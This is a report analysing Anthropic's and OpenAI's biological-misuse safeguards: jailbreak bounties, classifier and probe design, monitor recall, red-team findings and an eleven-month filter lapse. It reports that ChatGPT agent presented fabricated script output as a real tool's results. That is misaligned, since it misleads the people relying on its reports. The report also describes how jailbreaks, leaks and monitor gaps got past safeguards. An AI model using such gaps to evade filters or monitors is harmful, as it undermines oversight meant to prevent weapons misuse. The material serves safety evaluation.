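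Anthropic and the security company HackerOne run a bounty programme that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how widely it works. For a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find, the top payment is $520 an hour. The programme only works if finders would rather report a jailbreak than sell it, so Anthropic checks whether jailbreaks sell for more on the black market.

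Some researchers have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous biology. Anthropic lets their organisations use the model without some of the filters, after staff have checked that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. Monitoring continues, and Anthropic can switch the filters back on.

Anthropic's rapid response to a new jailbreak is to have a language model write many variations on it and retrain the classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 prompts from its past red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes to make and one or two hours to evaluate, but deploying it can take days. Deeper flaws may need a new kind of defence, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months.

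After the retraining, the share of harmless material that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic thinks more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this. But the classifier already blocked more than one in six of these questions before the retraining, so biologists were likely to notice it much more than the average user.

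### Thousands of hours of attempts

Before the launch, Anthropic had results from two large rounds of human testing. In the first, it invited 405 people to try to make the prototype answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 of them took an active part, for more than 3,000 hours in total. No single reported attack got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result mostly showed that strong protection was possible if the model became less useful.

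The second round was a public challenge in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the first question, four got the system to answer all eight. They each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The system withstood these attempts for the first five of the seven days.

Anthropic's safeguards report uses these four cases as evidence of how much effort a universal jailbreak takes. But according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company judged only one of the four methods truly universal and a second borderline.

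The ratio of 4 to 339 makes the filters look stronger than they were, because most people gave up early. Anthropic estimates that the participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or roughly 11 hours each. Fifty hours is not long for a skilled person with a serious motive, but few participants can have spent close to that, so the challenge provides little evidence about how many would have succeeded if they had.

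In other ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and on the sixth question every successful participant needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A novice with a real project would have to test the answers in the laboratory instead. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated persistent attackers and fixed the weaknesses they exploited.

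### What a jailbreak is worth

Even a successful jailbreak may give poor answers, because the methods that hide a question from the filters also make it harder for the model to answer well. In the public challenge, Anthropic scored answers by how many key details they contained. Across the eight questions, the jailbroken answers' total score was about 69% of a helpful-only model's. The jailbroken answers scored slightly higher on the second question, at 4.8 against 4.4, although Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as consistently much higher. Participants also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, so the gap probably overstates how much jailbreaking reduces answer quality.

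An uplift trial gives better evidence. Anthropic had 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience spend up to 16 hours planning how to obtain a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had the protected model with a ready-made jailbreak from an expert tester. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-only group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

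With eight people per group, the trial can't rule out that the jailbreak gave some help. The gap between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group is more informative because it was large enough to show up even in a small sample. Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may do less damage to the model's answers, and later tests supported the warning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second Anthropic paper on the filters, reports tests of two attack methods on Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other.

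### The version that went live

None of the large human tests used the classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller than the tested ones and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic admits that they might be easier to break. To compensate, it ran automated tests on the release candidate.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Attacks from earlier bounty testing that drew out substantial detail | 98.3% |
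| About 10,000 jailbreak versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Questions from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public question set that stands in for weapons knowledge | 64.6% |

The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing, blocked 93.1% of the attacks in the first row. The release candidate therefore let through about a quarter as many. This is a good sign but a limited one, because the attacks were a fixed set that nobody was adapting to the new classifiers.

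The two lowest figures come from public sets that leave out the most dangerous questions. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in them, so these results are not really failures. Blocking 72.3% of a virology test that omits clearly hazardous material suggests that the filters stopped many questions a working virologist might ask.

Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. The company found this acceptable because it thought an attacker would need steady help and that most jailbreaks would also make the answers worse. That judgment depends heavily on the first assumption. If a person could collect most of what they needed in a few days when a jailbreak was available, a filter that held for the rest of the year would offer much less protection. Anthropic said it would consider more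 costly measures if jailbreaks were available far more often than it expected.

### Protecting the weights

For the security half of ASL-3, Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Many were standard practice at security-conscious companies, such as allowing only approved software to run on staff computers and requiring further review of sensitive code changes.

Anthropic considers its limits on outbound data more unusual. A large model's weights are big files, so limiting the network's outbound speed makes them slow to copy out. If the limit is low enough, a thief who has already broken in would need so long that the security team should notice. In May 2025, Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It expected to reach a limit that low only over time, and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

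An employee who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Permission expires automatically, so one stolen account is less likely to expose the model. Anthropic had expected to need 5 to 10% of its staff for security. At launch, 5.2% worked in security or closely related roles, just within that range.

The security measures are much harder to evaluate than the filters. Anthropic reports audits, simulated break-ins and several security certifications, but no figure comparable to the 50-hour one for the filters, such as how long a hired team took to get near the weights. Publishing that might help attackers, but outsiders still have to take the security measures largely on trust. Critics also dispute which attackers the standard should cover.

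### A cheaper second generation

By January 2026, Anthropic had found serious weaknesses in its filters. Cunningham and colleagues report on a bounty in which testers submitted 695,000 queries to what the paper calls the last-generation system. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as attacks that got more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four attacks got all eight questions answered, which testers said took them 27 hours on average. The system was probably close to the one Anthropic launched with Opus 4, because this bounty and the company's pre-launch bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the guarded model.

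In the old design, one classifier checked only the question and another checked only the answer, so a pair that was harmful together could pass if each half looked harmless. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer in the context of the question. It was stronger but cost 50% more to run. To save money, they added a cheap first stage that can be wrong quite often, because it sends the conversations it flags to a better classifier instead of refusing them.

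The first stage of the final version is a linear probe rather than a separate language model. As Claude writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example with open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe adds about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

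Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for their shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. This lets the score stay low through a harmless opening and heavily penalises false alarms. During training they also average the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger the probe.

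In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations. For those, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs.

| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
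| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a large, believable drop in extra computing, from 23.7% for the research version to about 1% for Opus 4 traffic a year later.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless questions, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the research version, which the company measured on 5,000 conversations. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Most users would barely notice any of these rates, although an average over all traffic doesn't show how often people who work in biology are refused.

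The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities. But if vulnerabilities turn up at random, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even if the system were no better. The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group, which had eight vulnerabilities in roughly 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate.

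According to a footnote in the paper, testers in the bounty didn't find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe either, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. So a bounty in which no one finds a universal jailbreak doesn't show that the strongest attackers would fail.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken the protections of every system it has tested, finding universal jailbreaks each time, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the effort required has risen steeply in some cases. The time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse grew 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

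*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by an AISI researcher, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse could take 5 hours when those for other harmful content took 10 minutes, which is consistent with developers concentrating their defences on biology. These aren't measurements of ASL-3 specifically, and an expert's hours aren't directly comparable with a bounty hunter's. But 7 hours is far below the 50 in Anthropic's public challenge, and the bounty figures may well overstate how long the best attackers would need.

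Davies found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He concludes that resistance improves through investment in engineering, and that developers can't expect a smarter model to be safer against misuse automatically.

### Eleven months without filters

Jailbreak testing would never have found the biggest gap in the protections. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological filters had not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, until April 2026.

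The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives details from Anthropic's report. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, and the great majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. A software setting intended for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging, so the offline monitoring meant to catch such failures had no logs to check.

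Anthropic then ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from other use. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

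That conclusion seems reasonable, though it depends heavily on the model having flagged the right transcripts. The lapse also casts doubt on Anthropic's judgment in May 2025 that an attacker was unlikely to get in through an exemption from the filters. Anthropic based that judgment on the fact that it vetted exempt users itself, but it had already accidentally given tens of thousands of people a far looser exemption. It had also said that it would treat a period with the output filters down as worse than a period with a jailbreak available. By that measure, the eleven-month lapse on the contractor platforms was worse than having a jailbreak available for the same period.

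The first round of testing had already suggested that the surrounding software could fail even when the classifiers worked. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a coding error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output guard had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers should test the whole system, not just the classifier.

A smaller failure affected the same platforms in 2026. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

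Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the main gap was still open, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The August report raised this to "low" and said that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. It is therefore unknown whether Anthropic's filters let more through than its rivals' did.

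### From biology to other dangers

Anthropic has kept rebuilding the biological filters. According to an October 2026 entry in its record of safety goals, the company built an automated system for attacking the filters and compared that system with the bounties it ran between April and September, across three generations of production classifiers. Automated attacks could let Anthropic test each new version more often than human bounties allow, and might have helped address the concern that the released classifiers were never the ones people had spent thousands of hours trying to break.

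Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

The filters covered only biological weapons when Opus 4 came out, but by 2026 Anthropic described its protections as covering chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic now uses the same method against hacking. It launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity uses, and has drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. For Claude Opus 5, the security company NeuralTrust describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier, which is essentially the January 2026 design applied to cybersecurity.

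False alarms are a bigger problem when screening for hacking, because ordinary programmers need to look for flaws in their own code. The commentator Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers had been triggering in 42% of cases on one coding benchmark, and that this fell to 5% with Opus 5. The new rules let every user search source code for weaknesses but still block searches of compiled programs, which are more useful to attackers. Vetted defenders can apply to have more of the blocks lifted.

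Anthropic now uses the biological filters on models much stronger than the one it designed them for. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The original ASL-3 argument was about novices who depend on public jailbreaks and need weeks of guidance. A well-funded team of specialists could probably afford to develop its own jailbreak and would need fewer answers, so the 2025 test results are weaker evidence of how well the filters would hold up against such a team.

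### Did Opus 4 need ASL-3 after all?

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an answer. The February 2026 risk report names Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model still under ASL-2, which implies that Anthropic never moved Opus 4 back down to that level.

By then the question mattered much less in practice. Anthropic's newer models were stronger, and it had stopped trying to show that they were safe without the filters. It now applies the filters even to the mid-sized Sonnet line, which had stayed at ASL-2 in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was released with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, and Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1. A firm verdict on Opus 4 would have required another expensive trial of an ageing model. Removing the filters would have saved Anthropic very little, since the new ones added only about 1% to computing costs.

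## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent as High biological capability?

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Most published test results were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High three months earlier. The clearer change since then was that OpenAI had safeguards ready, having tried early versions on o3.

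### A model that does its own research

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it combines two earlier products: deep research, which searches the web in many steps and writes a report, and Operator, which carries out tasks in a visual browser. It can also run code in a terminal with limited network access and connect to a user's email and files.

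Users of an ordinary chatbot have to know what to ask and how to fit the answers together. An agent can do some of that work for them. Two virologists from SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent for about ten hours and found they could "stack" tasks, getting background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice from a single request. The model also gave more accurate citations than earlier ones, which made obscure publications easier to find. Both abilities could help a novice who doesn't know what to look for, though neither replaces hands-on laboratory skill.

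Browsing also makes test results harder to interpret, because a model can score well by finding the answers online, a problem OpenAI calls contamination. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that only one version of its models, o3 with browsing and without refusal training, had beaten the median expert at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, by 43% to 42%. By July OpenAI had removed more contaminated results, and the same version's score fell below the expert's. Looking things up isn't always cheating, since an attacker could do it too, but copying the answer to a published test question is poor evidence that a model could solve a new problem.

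### What the biological tests showed

OpenAI ran four question-based tests on ChatGPT agent, the same four it had used for o3.

| Test | Task | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Give written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some with images | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
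| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to fix errors in published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | The highest score of any model, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things people learn by doing the work or knowing the right colleagues | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%) and below the expert consensus (80%), like the other models |

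ChatGPT agent had a clear lead only on ProtocolQA, where every model still did worse than the median expert. The virology questions couldn't separate it from its predecessors, because even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average on them. OpenAI doesn't explain why 20% is a meaningful level for the long-form questions.

Eight outside specialists from SecureBio tested a helpful-only version by hand and judged it roughly as capable as o3, except on tasks that required finding and analysing several sources. It did better on those tasks, and they thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

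The evidence behind that view is suggestive but thin. From its hardest biology test, SecureBio picked ten questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. With o3's 15% chance of answering each question correctly, ChatGPT agent would still have got four or more right about 5% of the time. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually failed, ChatGPT agent failed as well. It scored lower than o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but those results are hard to use because the product apparently changed during testing and began to answer after a single short burst of reasoning.

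The results on SecureBio's agent tasks were mixed.

- ChatGPT agent scored perfectly in nearly every run of a task that involved designing DNA fragments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a helpful-only o3 scored perfectly on it too.
- It partly succeeded at a task that required getting round a safeguard to obtain a pathogen, and avoided an error that had tended to stop earlier models.
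- It couldn't install a protein-design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same after similar failures.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They rated its knowledge and troubleshooting close to those of a specialist, and gave it an average success rate of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. It did worse on the product's most novel function, agentic tasks such as operating biological design tools, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

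These experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience. Some of its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. But the experts thought a resourceful, persistent novice using the model would be a real threat. OpenAI's High threshold describes roughly this kind of person, and a few hours of questioning can't show how far such a person would get.

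Specialists from Signature Science designed scenarios to test whether the model could help create new kinds of threat, and rated none of its attempts as reaching the Critical level. The model could summarise published work on novel threats, but it didn't help significantly with designing one that was feasible and dangerous.

### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also ran a human study, but it used a pre-release version of the product instead of a helpful-only model, so it tested the safeguards more than the model's underlying ability. Participants without the relevant biological background took two one-hour quizzes on producing abrin (a plant toxin) and anthrax. For one quiz they had a search engine and other ordinary resources, and for the other they also had ChatGPT agent. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

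| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3% (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9% (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7% (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a difference of 0.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d). It tested whether the effect was larger than that. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, and OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT agent did not have a large effect on people's answers.

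A high p-value in such a test means only that the study failed to show a large effect, which doesn't rule one out. The opposite test, of whether the effect was smaller than 0.6, would have given p-values of about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The evidence against a large effect is therefore borderline for abrin and fairly good for anthrax. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effects at about 0.26 standard deviations for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax. The 95% interval for abrin runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which is consistent with a moderate benefit.

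OpenAI later cites this study as evidence that novices can't gain much by collecting harmless-looking information a little at a time. The study seems too weak to support that claim, because an hour-long quiz can't measure what someone could collect over the weeks or months that OpenAI expects a real attacker to need.

### What changed after o3?

OpenAI says it classified ChatGPT agent as High in response to gradual progress. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. Increases that might each look minor could together take a model over the threshold.

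This reasoning makes sense for a gradual trend. If OpenAI had waited for a model dramatically better than the last one, it might never have classified any model as High. But the same reasoning would have applied about as well in April, or even in February.

*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the watchdog blog ailabwatch, makes essentially this objection. ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, and o3 had beaten 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. On this view, OpenAI was reasonable to classify ChatGPT agent as High, but it had never explained why it had earlier judged that o3 couldn't meaningfully help novices and left it below High. The decision on o3 wasn't necessarily a breach, because OpenAI's rules, unlike Anthropic's, didn't require it to rule out the danger, but the public couldn't tell where the threshold for High was.

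A change in the product explains some of the difference, but probably not much. Since February, OpenAI had been selling an agent that did long research tasks online. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes its model as an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI used the same "on the cusp" language about its models then, but didn't classify the product as High. ChatGPT agent added a visual browser and a terminal, but in the expert sessions it was weaker at agentic tasks than at answering questions.

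OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent's biology capabilities more thoroughly than o3's. The biology tests it listed for o3 were the four sets of questions in the table above, and it added the SecureBio assessment, the Signature Science scenarios and the expert sessions for ChatGPT agent. People who work with pathogens may well have noticed something that the question sets missed, and SecureBio's comments on research tasks support this. However, SecureBio found the model close to o3 on everything else.

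Of the changes before the release, the readiness of the safeguards best fits the timing. OpenAI wrote in April that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future" and that it was investing more in safeguards. It repeated the forecast on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), and disclosed that it had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3 and other models it considered below High. It had used that experience to improve the filters and sort out problems with human review. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent a month after that post.

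Since a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, calling o3 High in April might have delayed it, while by July the same label was much less of a burden to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. The motive wouldn't discredit OpenAI, because a company that expects to need a safeguard ought to build it early and test it on a weaker model. But a classification that depends partly on whether safeguards are ready is a poor guide to what a model can do. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found limited help from models of that generation, so in hindsight it gives no strong reason to think that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold either.

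### How the safeguards work

OpenAI designed its safeguards around an attacker who keeps asking the model for help over weeks or months, much as Anthropic had. It mapped the steps such an attacker would need to complete and gave priority to essential steps that many kinds of attacker would face and that AI could help with a lot. Although the High threshold concerns novices, OpenAI also tried to stop experts from getting help with known biological threats.

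OpenAI then sorted biological content into three groups, which all the other safeguards refer to. "Biological weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use biology" covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating biological agents, and vaccine researchers might also need this help. "Low risk dual use biology" covers general explanations.

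OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help with high-risk dual-use work. It tested this on prompts that specialists with relevant PhDs had used to attack a pre-release version, and on risky prompts like those from ordinary users. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of the specialists' prompts and 96.9% of the others, compared with 77.9% and 90.5% for o4-mini.

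A two-stage monitor handles what gets past the training. A fast classifier first flags text about biology, then a slower reasoning model assigns the flagged text to a group and determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of the product's traffic, including users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. Anthropic's January 2026 filters have a comparable two-stage design.

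For each stage, OpenAI reports recall (the share of relevant content that the filter catches) and precision (the share of flagged content that is relevant). The fast classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision. The reasoning monitor had 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision, but it was tested on deliberately hard examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. More than a third of what it flagged in that set was acceptable, and OpenAI admits that the filters will sometimes block safe uses.

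As a rough illustration of how the layers combine, if the two stages worked independently, they would catch about 80% of the hard cases (0.960 × 0.838). The training fails on 12.1% of the specialists' prompts, so about 2.4% of such prompts would get through all the layers. This is not an estimate of the real failure rate, because the three figures come from different test sets, and all ordinary requests and most hostile ones are much easier to handle.

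Even so, it falls far short of what OpenAI said it needed. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that neither 99% nor one in 100,000 would be good enough. "We basically need, like, near perfection," he said. He added that human monitors would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed.

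Account enforcement is therefore essential. Automated systems and biological-threat specialists review conversations, and OpenAI bans people who try to use the model to create a biological threat. It may report extreme cases to the police. A persistent attacker can try many times to get past the filters, but each failed attempt gives OpenAI a chance to notice. To test this, OpenAI ran two days of its own testers' attacks through the review process. Every tester active in that period ended up in the high-risk queue, and staff banned them all. The result is good, but the test was easy because the testers asked for dangerous material all day and had no reason to hide it.

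After release, a rapid-response team investigates and fixes reported jailbreaks, and a bounty programme invites selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that because users can watch the agent work, forbidden information may briefly appear in a summary of its reasoning even if the monitor then blocks the final answer. The company thinks this information is unlikely to be detailed enough to matter.

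### What the attackers found

OpenAI explained in June that few people are good at this kind of testing. Most people skilled at breaking AI systems can't tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice at breaking AI systems. OpenAI used both groups and paired them for the most sophisticated attacks.

Sixteen experienced testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions for ChatGPT agent. Of these, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. In 25 other cases, testers reported that the model had been too cautious.

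FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three ways past some of the defences, but none past all of them. It thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested comparably. It also warned that the system relies heavily on a monitor of the model's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system.

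The UK's AISI had more success against the safeguards, starting with an earlier set on o3. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks that OpenAI could reproduce on early versions of ChatGPT agent. AISI had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get, including the text of OpenAI's content policy and the monitors' private reasoning. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for more testing.

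Those repairs surely improved the product, but they make it harder to say how secure it was on release. As ailabwatch notes, once a company has fixed every known vulnerability, the test results no longer show how hard it is to find another. AISI has broken every system it has tested, which suggests that more vulnerabilities remained.

### Praise and doubts

Teran wrote *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for the biology programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. She praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed account and inviting outsiders to attack the system. She also asks how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access, and how fast it could intervene against a real attacker.

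ailabwatch was more critical but still rated OpenAI's work about as good as that of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and better than that of any other AI company. It saw the release as a turning point, because OpenAI was now arguing that a product was safe thanks to its safeguards and not just because the model lacked dangerous abilities. So weaknesses in the safeguards mattered more than before. It doubted most of all that the system could stop sophisticated users from jailbreaking it repeatedly. It also doubted that bans would work, since people can open new accounts. OpenAI does have measures against returning offenders, but it gives no figures for how well they work.

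OpenAI published the least detail about security. Its rules require stronger protection against theft for a High model, but the system card has just one general paragraph on access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. ailabwatch calls this "vacuous" and complains that OpenAI doesn't clearly state whether it meets its own High standard. Anthropic had published much more detail about its security controls two months earlier.

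### GPT-5 and the open models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and treated its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as High too. The company was franker about its reasons this time, writing that the model "remains on the cusp" and that it had chosen the High label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. gpt-5-thinking scored close to o3 on SecureBio's tests, the results of which OpenAI published with the model.

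| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

On a new OpenAI test of errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point. By August, the High label seems to have become a policy choice for OpenAI's strongest models. That was the cautious choice, but it makes the date of the first High classification weak evidence of when the ability appeared.

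By contrast, OpenAI judged that gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models, fell below High even after it fine-tuned them adversarially to see how dangerous someone could make them. It ran this test because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its refusals, and the developer can't filter the model's answers, ban its users or withdraw it.

For ChatGPT agent, a High label meant switching on safeguards that largely existed already. Almost none of those safeguards would work on a model running on someone else's computer, so labeling gpt-oss High would probably have stopped its release. Borderline cases therefore deserve more suspicion and more outside checking when the model is open-weight.

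### Selling a High model to other companies

GPT-5 also created a new problem for enforcement because it was the first High model in OpenAI's API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own products. OpenAI may not know who a developer's users are, so if dangerous requests arrive, it can be hard to tell whether the developer or one of its users is responsible.

OpenAI responded by letting developers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can ban one user without blocking the developer's whole product. If it sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends that the developer use the identifiers, and it may cut off a developer who refuses. For flagged users, it may withhold an answer until the monitor has checked it. It can also ask developers for proof of identity, and it screens traffic even for customers whose conversations it has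 agreed not to store.

OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors for GPT-5 without retesting them, but outsiders did try to jailbreak the new model. In one campaign, 19 testers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 277 of 28,367 attempts (0.98%) produced good jailbreak reports. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading mistakes.

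AISI again got further than anyone else, finding several jailbreaks that defeated the model's refusals without making its answers worse. One evaded every layer of protection, and OpenAI was still fixing it when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and been banned. This is plausible for someone using one account, but it depends on the enforcement system that ailabwatch had doubted.

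### High as the normal setting

OpenAI kept testing its later models for biological risk. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company used targeted attacks to test that model's biological safeguards and abilities before releasing it in April. By July, the High label also covered less capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies it to all three models in that family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, which accompanied a new default model for free users, extended the label to new versions of Sol and Luna, so it now covered everyday chat.

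OpenAI has also kept working on the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and better known for its hacking ability. It describes training against automated attackers and tests that include biological prompts. Half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that was not used in training, which makes the good results more convincing. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply stricter limits, covering a wider range of dual-use topics, to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, so it can restrict a suspicious account without banning it.

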